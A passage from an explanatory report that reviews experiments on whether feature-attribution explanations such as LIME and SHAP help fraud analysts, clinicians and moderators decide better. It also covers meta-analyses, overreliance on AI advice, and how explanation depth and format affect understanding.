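| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 9.0% |
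| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.7% |

None of the real explanations significantly changed the analysts' accuracy or the amount of revenue lost compared with the score alone, and the placebo explanations gave very similar results. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

Analysts had the highest accuracy in the table with LIME, and also the largest losses, though the losses may be due to chance. They approved more orders with LIME, which would explain both results: most approvals were correct because 85 per cent of orders were legitimate, but more fraud also got through. Approving every order would have been 85 per cent accurate, better than the analysts in any row. It would also have lost about 13 per cent of possible revenue, more than the analysts in any row, if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average.

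The times appear to include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order. Analysts escalated 5.9 per cent of orders when they had only the details and 2.2 per cent when they also had the score. If so, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. TreeSHAP then added about 10 seconds of the analyst's own time to each order and the random features added about 11, so six lines about an order seem to take about as long to read whether or not they are meaningful.

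The analysts noticed the difference between real explanations and placebos. They said they were sure of their decision on 24 per cent of orders with the score alone, 27 per cent with TreeSHAP, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. The increase for TreeSHAP was not significant. With the placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the quality of the information much lower. Yet they decided about equally well with real explanations and with placebos. LIME made them the most confident without improving their decisions, so a retailer that chose an explanation method by asking its analysts would probably have picked LIME.

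### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to the experimental design, particularly the unrealistic share of fraud in the 2021 experiment. Both papers report how much fraud the analysts caught and how many honest orders they blocked, so accuracy can be recalculated for other fraud rates. If only 15 per cent of the orders in 2021 had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same proportion of fraud and blocked the same proportion of honest orders, their accuracy would have been about 72 per cent with the score and 79 per cent with SHAP. With equal numbers of fraudulent and honest orders in 2022, it would have been about 69 per cent with the score and 64 per cent with TreeSHAP. SHAP still looks helpful in the first experiment and unhelpful in the second, so the fraud rate's effect on the accuracy calculation doesn't explain the disagreement.

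Most of the difference between the 2021 and 2022 results comes from how the analysts did with the score alone. They caught 25 per cent of the fraud with it in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, so the explanations had a much larger drop to make up in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud do badly when half the orders are fraudulent. That is plausible, but it should have hurt the analysts at every stage, not mainly when they had the score. Perhaps they had learned to use the score better by 2022. The new option to escalate may also have helped, since the researchers counted every escalated order as a correct decision. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered.

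The 2022 experiment is the better guide to practice because it is closer to the real job and has placebos, larger samples and a measure of cost, but it has serious weaknesses. Only three analysts were available, and they may not be typical of fraud analysts elsewhere. They also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could partly explain the improvement in accuracy when the score appeared. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw and the placebos were the last. The researchers think the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then, which would make TreeSHAP look worse than it is.

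The explanations may have had an effect even though the difference was not significant. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) recalculated the losses with margins of error. The plausible range was 6.8 to 11.2 per cent of possible revenue with the score alone and 7.8 to 11.6 per cent with TreeSHAP. The experiment could have missed a real saving or loss of two percentage points, and either would matter to a large retailer.

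Martin and colleagues also tested whether the explanations contained anything useful that the analysts had missed. They trained models to stand in for the analysts, giving each one the order details, the score and, in most versions, one method's attributions. They trained each model on 1,000 orders and tested it on 500 more. The models with attributions did not do significantly better than those without. This is expected, because attributions add no new facts about the customer. Attributions could still help a person in a hurry find the relevant fields, but that wouldn't help a model that already processes every field.

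Analysts might save time by reading the explanation instead of the order, although nobody has tried this with real analysts. A stand-in given only the score and TreeInterpreter's six features lost 7.2 per cent of revenue, compared with 7.1 per cent for one given the whole order. In interviews, the analysts asked for the important information in one window so that they wouldn't have to scroll. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier orders. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and got faster, while another double-checked them. Analysts might check less in normal work, so the experiment may overstate how much explanations slow people down.

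### Whether explanations change what doctors do

Medical experiments often leave out the comparison between a prediction with an explanation and the same prediction without one. In a 2018 experiment that Amarasinghe and colleagues describe, five anaesthetists judged the risk that patients' blood oxygen would fall too low during surgery. They did better with a system that combined predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Since none of them used the predictions without SHAP, the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

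When researchers have compared an AI's prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation, the explanation has usually added little. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a heatmap of the parts of the scan that had influenced it. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

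Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, measured how far doctors follow advice. They gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients and asked them to estimate each patient's chance of surviving in intensive care. The physicians then saw an estimate that they believed came from one of two AI systems, and could revise their own. Both systems actually gave the same estimate, taken from a published scoring formula. One showed only the number, while the other added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it. All the values in the chart were random, and some of the factors were fictional.

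The measure was weight on advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A physician who starts at 40 per cent, sees advice of 70 per cent and ends at 50 per cent has moved a third of the way and scores 0.33. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they accepted it fully. The median was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians did not change their estimate in 30 per cent of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway towards the advice.

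The chart seems to have affected trust more than behaviour. At least seven months after the sessions, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. The median was 4 out of 10 for the system with no chart and 7 for the one whose chart showed random values. Not everyone remembered by then, so the ratings may reflect a general belief that explanations are good. Some physicians had questioned parts of the chart during the sessions. The study did not test a chart with genuine values, which might have influenced them more. The researchers report how far physicians followed the advice, but not whether following it made their estimates more accurate.

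Results from other studies of trust are mixed. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, from 2023, found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when professionals saw explanations as well as a model's output. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, from 2026, attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules all increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicted which patients would get worse. Neither result shows whether explanations would improve doctors' decisions.

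The most enthusiastic response came from users of a sepsis test authorised by US regulators. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the test's screen with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, said every time that the values had improved their understanding, and unanimously preferred the screen that had them. By contrast, about half of the heart specialists Haas and colleagues interviewed misunderstood or were unsure about part of a SHAP chart. Both findings could be right, since it is easier to see which test result raised a patient's risk score than to know what the units mean or what the score is measured against. Watson and colleagues mainly measured whether clinicians read the values correctly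 and felt they understood better, so their study doesn't show whether SHAP improved sepsis diagnosis.

### Explanations of biased models

People often argue that explanations will help doctors notice when a model is using the wrong information. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models that advised them were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

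About half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas each model had relied on. Like LIME and SHAP, these heatmaps show which parts of the input mattered, though they were made with a different method. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes a heatmap from the age-biased model that highlights bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, but not the lungs, where a doctor would look for pneumonia. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

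Without AI, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and, according to the trade publication The Hospitalist, by 9.1 with them. Jabbour said that the heatmaps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. She had expected clinicians to notice the problem because the highlighted areas were obviously unrelated to the disease.

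The students in the wolf and husky experiment reacted very differently to LIME's highlights, but they had studied machine learning. A clinician without that background might see a highlighted collarbone and assume the computer had found something there. The students were also judging the classifier itself, whereas the clinicians had a patient to diagnose and could ignore the heatmap. The clinicians' study was an online survey, and clinicians might look more carefully when a real patient is in front of them, or less carefully if they are busy.

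Explanations may fail to help partly because of where users direct their attention. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations with safe and unsafe AI advice. Physicians looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, which suggests they noticed something was wrong, but they did not look noticeably more at any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe. How much they looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful they said it was.

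### A favourable result for insulin dosing

Some experiments do report better decisions, including the one in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024). But that experiment used a mock-up algorithm whose advice was always correct so, like Lim and Perrault's, it can't measure overreliance.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case. Eight clinicians in China used patient records to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They first decided alone, then with a dose recommended by an AI, and finally with the recommended dose and an explanation. The explanation used a method related to SHAP that gives attributions to pairs of features as well as single ones. The standard for a correct dose was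 the recommendation of three specialists.

| What the clinicians had | Average difference from the specialists' dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

With the explanation, clinicians chose doses significantly closer to the specialists' than they had without any AI. Compared with seeing only the recommended dose, the improvement was 0.12 units, which was not significant and is small in practice, since insulin pens usually deliver whole or half units. The benefit was clear only among the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart and always with more help than before, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the cases.

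The explanations were unusual because, after doctors had reviewed early versions, the researchers added constraints to steer the method away from reasons that conflicted with medical knowledge. For example, one constraint discouraged explanations in which a fall in blood sugar counted towards a higher insulin dose. The constraints raised the overlap between the ten top-ranked reasons and those that specialists would give from 59 to 81 per cent. They probably make the explanations easier to accept, but they could also hide cases in which the model did raise the dose because blood sugar was falling.

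He and colleagues also tested a form of placebo by shuffling the attributions among the features in ten cases without telling the clinicians. The benefit, calculated from accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss, particularly for junior doctors. The experienced fraud analysts had done about as well with random features as with real ones. Ten cases and eight clinicians are too few to settle why the results differ, but inexperienced doctors may gain more from good explanations and lose more from bad ones because they rely on them more.

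## Pooled results on explanations and reliance

Many experiments on explanations had too few participants to detect a small benefit. A meta-analysis makes small effects easier to detect by combining the results of many experiments into one estimate. The meta-analyses all show that people decide better with AI advice than without it, and that adding an explanation makes little further difference on average. Most proposed reasons for this small difference concern reliance, meaning how readily people follow advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

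### The size of the effect

Experiments measure performance on different scales, so a meta-analysis converts each result to a standardised difference. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers nine papers with usable results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27, including some of the same papers. Both compared people who got advice and an explanation with people who got only the advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared results from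 systems that gave explanations with results from systems that didn't, which is a less direct comparison.

| Meta-analysis | Papers | Gain over no AI, with explanations | Gain from adding an explanation to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 (plausible range −0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 27 | 0.52 | 0.09 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 74 | 0.62 | None found (the gain over no AI was 0.65 without explanations) |

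If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 6 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 is about half a percentage point. Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear assignment of people to groups. The gain was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, just short of significance.

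Only Haag gives a separate figure for feature attributions, a significant gain of 0.11. The figures for similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) were not significant, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. Haag's feature attributions also include heatmaps and charts of overall feature importance, so 0.11 is not an estimate for LIME and SHAP alone. Of the eleven comparisons behind Schemmer and colleagues' figure of 0.07, at most four involved feature attributions, and three of those came from Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether people saw an explanation, but not what kind. They suggest that researchers give explanations less attention, but an average over every kind could hide a kind that works.

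Explanations might help more once people have had a chance to learn from them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. With explanations and this feedback, people using AI outperformed the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.30, but they fell short of it by 0.31 when they had explanations without feedback. The 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately.

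In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 newer results on generative AI. Gains over unaided people were larger when the AI gave an explanation. But this finding again comes from comparing different experiments, and the researchers excluded simple classifiers, so it has little bearing on LIME and SHAP.

Explanations have a clearer link with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies. But more trust isn't necessarily better. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), greater trust and perceived understanding partly explained why people given explanations followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

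### Following right and wrong advice alike

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested highlights generated by LIME on crowdworkers, who judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The researchers picked reviews on which the AI was right 84 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone, which left room for each to correct the other's mistakes. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score.

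On the beer reviews, people were 82 per cent accurate alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88 per cent when LIME's highlights were added. Highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand did not significantly improve on LIME's. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Berger and colleagues expect explanations to help when people get this feedback. Participants with the AI's help outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well without explanations.

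The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, and on law school admission questions with written explanations, people tended to do better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. On the book reviews, though, highlights improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

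Whether more agreement with a model helps depends on which decisions it changes. Suppose a model advises a moderator to keep or remove each of 100 posts and is right about 80 of them. If showing explanations raises agreement by 10 percentage points on both right and wrong advice, the moderator accepts 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, although the moderator is no better at spotting errors. This could explain some of the small gains in the meta-analyses.

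A good moderator already accepts nearly all the right advice, so agreement with it has little room to rise. Suppose instead that the display persuades moderators to give up half of their overrides, regardless of whether those overrides were correct. Here are three moderators who each override the model on 20 posts:

| Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Accuracy without the display | Accuracy with the display |
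|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 92% | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 16 | 68% | 74% |

The display harms the first moderator and helps the third. With only two options, either the moderator or the model must be right whenever they disagree, so the break-even point is 50 per cent correct overrides. Moderators don't need to match the model's 80 per cent on the posts they override. With more than two options, both can be wrong, and the display does harm if the moderator is right more often than the model on the overridden posts.

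The third moderator improves but would still do better by accepting everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in real experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because such people also know better when to override it. In one set of experiments that shared a design, people classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people reached 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

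### Appropriate reliance

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting correct advice. Researchers often call reliance appropriate if people accept all correct advice and reject all incorrect advice. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld object to this definition in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Suppose two loan applications are identical and the model recommends approving both, but only one borrower repays. By this definition, the lender should have followed the advice in only one case, though nobody could have told the two apart. The definition also ignores what people do after rejecting advice. Someone who spots every error but can't solve the problem unaided would count as relying on the model perfectly, yet still get many answers wrong.

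Fok and Weld prefer to define appropriate reliance as following the model whenever it is more likely than the person to be right. By that standard, the first moderator in the table should resist the display's influence and the third should accept it completely. Neither moderator can know this without some idea of how often their own overrides have been right.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

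Fok and Weld also offer a theory of why explanations so rarely improve decisions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do better than both the model and themselves, people must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps them do this only if it lets them check the answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves.
3. Feature attributions describe how the model reached its answer, which is a different matter from whether the answer is right.
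4. That description rarely settles whether the answer is right, because a model can be wrong for plausible reasons or right for bad ones.

Attributions will therefore rarely improve decisions more than the model's advice alone does. In one example, a film review begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The model labels the review positive, and the explanation highlights the praise. The explanation looks sound because the highlighted words are positive. To find the mistake, a user has to read the review to the end, which is the same work as judging it without the explanation.

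The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since an explanation could also help by exposing a bad model. Fok and Weld accept that a doctor should worry if the explanation for a lung cancer diagnosis highlights an area of the scan outside the lungs. But the diagnosis could still be right, and the doctor would have to start again from the scan, so the explanation saves no work. No explanation could let anyone check some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome is still in the future.

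Highlights can meet the condition when the text contains the proof. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the system answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia lets them confirm it at a glance. A moderator could check a flag just as quickly if the policy banned a particular slur in every context, although a missing highlight would not show that a post was harmless. The highlight helps by showing where to look, and the size of the weight hardly matters. According to Fok and Weld, faithfulness also matters little for a single decision, since a reader who can confirm the answer doesn't need to know how the model found it.

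The researchers support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone every time. In the other 24, most of which used feature attributions, this happened only three times, and in those cases people did as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but the researchers classified the explanations after they knew the results. Explanations also vary in how much checking they allow, so classifying them leaves room for judgement. A stronger test would vary how easily people can use an explanation to check the answer, then measure what they do.

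### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran such a test over five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

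On small and medium mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw only the answer. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the route reduced overreliance and appeared to improve accuracy. Overreliance was also lower when the route was easier to follow than a written list of turns, and when a correct answer earned more money.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as people weighing effort against benefit. People can accept the advice, solve the maze themselves or check the route. Accepting takes almost no effort, and even a perfect check would change this AI's answer only one time in five. Checking becomes attractive when it is much easier than solving the maze and a mistake would matter a lot. On a small maze, checking saves little effort over solving, so people don't check, even though the explanation lets them.

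Most attribution displays help users check an answer even less than the route shown on a small maze does. A moderator can read a short post in seconds, and the highlights don't show whether it breaks the rules. Highlights are more likely to help with a long document in which one passage would settle the question, as when a fact-checker looks for a figure in an official report. This reasoning extrapolates from mazes, which have one correct answer and require no expertise. A review of research on reliance, *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), argues that the field has largely overlooked realistic decisions.

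### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which means adding features that push people to think a decision through, such as asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The benefit was also greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so it may not reach the users who most need it.

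Another drawback of forcing is that people also reject more of the correct advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this happened in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment. Kokje and colleagues (2026) report the same trade-off in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where they delayed the AI's advice and showed it selectively.

In the example of the three moderators, forcing would have the opposite effect to the display. If it doubled their overrides from 10 to 20 and each moderator's overrides were correct as often as before, the first moderator's accuracy would rise from 86 to 92 per cent and the third's would fall from 74 to 68. Before deciding whether to make its moderators answer first, a platform would therefore need to know how often they are right when they disagree with the model.

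## Fitting depth and format to the reader

Checking an explanation takes effort, and a fuller explanation usually takes more. Explanation depth is how much of a model's reasoning an explanation shows, and in how much detail. Designers set it by deciding separately how many features to show, how accurately to describe their effects, how much of the mechanism to describe, and how much context to add, such as the normal range for a blood test. They also choose the format. The same attributions could appear as a bar chart, coloured words or a sentence, but a counterfactual explanation would need information that attributions don't contain.

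Most experiments on explanation depth have used simple rules or recommendations rather than LIME or SHAP. They suggest that leaving out information can harm understanding, and that unfamiliar concepts slow readers down more than extra length does. Lay readers clearly like having context added to SHAP values, but it is less certain that the context helps them understand more.

### Completeness and accuracy

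Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, separate two dimensions of depth. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. A LIME display limited to one word is less complete than one with ten. LIME's formula for "sick performance" is complete as a list of words because it includes both, but it isn't fully sound because it doesn't reproduce the classifier's score.

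The researchers varied both dimensions in a music recommender and tested it with 17 people who had no background in computer science. Each participant named five artists they liked. The system found people with similar tastes, picked other artists those people listened to, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Participants then listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

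| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Examples of the real decision trees | 15 similar listeners, a confidence score and a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Complete but less sound | A rule about a single feature, such as loudness | The same | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest trust scores |
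| Sound but less complete | Examples of the real decision trees | 5 similar listeners | Understanding among the worst |
| Medium on both | One simplified tree | 10 similar listeners and a confidence score | Mostly among the lowest scores for understanding |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. That may be right, but each version had only four or five readers. They also scored understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, which favours people who had read more and so had more to say.

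Some additions seem to have helped more than others. Only two participants mentioned the confidence score, once each. Few referred to the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation.

Oversimplifying caused problems too. One participant who saw the single-feature rule complained, "It says loudness again", and couldn't understand why the system kept ignoring everything else. A moderator whose display highlights only the top word in each post might react the same way.

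All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though every version included a full list of its inputs. So listing a model's inputs may not be enough to keep readers from assuming it uses others.

These participants had set aside up to two hours to study recommendations made for them. The Snapchat moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, so we can infer little from the success of the fullest version about what a moderator should see.

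### Length and unfamiliar concepts

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harder different kinds of complexity make an explanation to use. The researchers recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and kept the 367 who qualified, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants read sets of if-then rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one fitted the rules, or judge whether changing one fact would alter it.

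Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the researchers named these concepts and defined them separately than when they wrote out the conditions in full each time. The researchers had expected the names to save time.

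None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. People under time pressure might make more mistakes instead of taking longer. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and these were the people most likely to struggle with a complicated explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which tested only the checking task, likewise reports that more complex explanations took longer to use and satisfied people less.

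An extra bar on a SHAP chart may therefore slow a reader down less than a term like "base value" or "log-odds". If a new concept also added six seconds in moderation, it would take up a third of the time the Snapchat moderators spent on a post. The result for named concepts suggests writing "the average score for all applicants" on the chart instead of defining "baseline" in a legend. But puzzles about aliens are very different from attribution displays, and we can't use them to determine how many words LIME should highlight.

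The kind of question also mattered. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of changing a fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Rejected loan applicants usually want to know what would happen if something changed. People find this the hardest question to answer even with the full rules in front of them, which is a reason to give applicants the answer.

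More detail can also change how much people rely on a system. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which very detailed explanations from clinical decision support systems increased trust but also led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust. Adding detail to reassure doctors may therefore also make them less likely to question a wrong recommendation.

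### Detail on request

One way to serve readers with different amounts of time is to show a simple explanation first and let them open more detail. Springer and Whittaker (2018) argue for this in *Progressive Disclosure*, based on two studies. In the first, users expected a system that gave continual feedback on its workings to perform better than a less transparent one, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the feedback was distracting and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about the system. The second study suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at the start, even if it hides possible errors.

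Hiding errors is a bad idea for moderators, whose job includes catching the classifier's mistakes, though it might suit someone getting used to a low-stakes app. The moderators' opening screen can leave out the mechanism, but it should show signs that the classifier may be wrong, such as a score close to the threshold.

A few of the end users interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, suggested showing only the ranking of features, with the scores available on request, or letting users hide every feature below a cut-off. With SHAP, a cut-off can hide most of an explanation. Suppose one word in a comment has an attribution of +0.10 and fifteen others have +0.02 each. A cut-off of 0.05 leaves only the first word visible, although the hidden words together contribute 0.30, three times as much. A single bar for "all other words" would show their combined contribution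 without adding much to the chart.

Optional detail helps only people who open it, and designers may overestimate how many will. About half the nurses in the Taiwanese hospital regularly looked at their SHAP explanations. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), experts rated interactivity among the most important qualities of an explanation for decision support, but end users disagreed. The paper recommends that decision-support explanations show how uncertain the prediction is and what the explanation cannot do. Those warnings belong on the opening screen, since the people who most need them may never click for more.

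### Context for non-experts

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested additions to real SHAP values in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. Several of them worked for the insurer AXA. They showed 80 young adults in Paris, none with expertise in AI or insurance, how a model had priced a car policy for a fictional 43-year-old and her 21-year-old daughter. Each feature had a card showing its effect on the price, in green if it lowered the price and red if it raised it.

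Some participants also got context. An introduction explained how the system set prices and how to read the cards. On each card, a note from an insurance expert explained why the feature might matter in general. An extra card stated that the model did not use gender, which addresses the kind of false assumption that the music listeners made. Some participants, with or without this context, could explore the explanation by re-sorting the cards and seeing what the price would be with, for example, a different car.

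| Cards showed | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| SHAP values and context | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| SHAP values and exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| SHAP values, context and exploration | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Across the four groups, context raised the score by 1.15 answers, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and clearly increased satisfaction. Exploration also increased satisfaction but had no measurable effect on understanding, so people's favorite version was not the one they understood best.

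The benefit for understanding, if real, may be narrow. Some questions were about whether a feature affected the price at all, and others about whether it would have the same effect for another customer. The added text probably answered some of these directly. Participants didn't have to predict a price, the kind of task that most SHAP readers in Chromik and colleagues' study failed. The researchers also added all the context at once, so the experiment can't show whether the introduction, the expert's notes or the gender card helped most.

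An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues had the opposite result for exploration. According to Bove and colleagues, letting people interact with a model in that experiment improved their understanding but not their satisfaction. Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any effort to explain a price pleases them. This might account for the satisfaction ratings in their own study, but it doesn't explain why exploring didn't improve people's understanding.

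Experts may not need the same help as laypeople. In the survey and interviews for *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople reported the clearest improvement when contextual text accompanied SHAP charts, while experts preferred something concise. Doctors still asked Haas and colleagues for normal ranges, but these are more concise than a paragraph of text.

### Choosing a format

The evidence doesn't favour one format for everyone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people that compared LIME, another attribution method and counterfactual images, which are versions of a scan altered to change the model's answer. The counterfactual images did better than both attribution methods on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. Yet 12 of the 15 clinicians whom Haas and colleagues interviewed preferred SHAP's bar chart to a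 table of counterfactual blood values. How easily people can read a counterfactual explanation depends on how it is displayed, since they can compare two images at a glance but have to judge several numbers at once in a table.

The review also reports two small experiments with formats that make clinicians compare possibilities. In one, with 10 participants, showing evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy compared with showing a single prediction. In the other, with 16 participants, showing similar past cases improved accuracy, particularly among specialists. Both formats give the reader something to weigh against the model's answer, which a highlighted region doesn't do. The experiments were too small to establish how well these formats would work in a busy clinic.

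Patients and doctors may want different formats for the same diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and "patient proxies", who stood in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. Perhaps patients care more about what could change. Their satisfaction doesn't show that they understood the counterfactuals better. A counterfactual about a model's prediction is also not medical advice, because lowering a blood value might lower a risk score without making the patient healthier.

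### Matching explanations to jobs

Many organisations would find it easiest to design one explanation for each job, because they already know who is a moderator and who is an engineer. People in different jobs do ask different questions. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output within their existing routines, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Explanations designed around the experts' priorities would give clinicians information they hadn't asked for.

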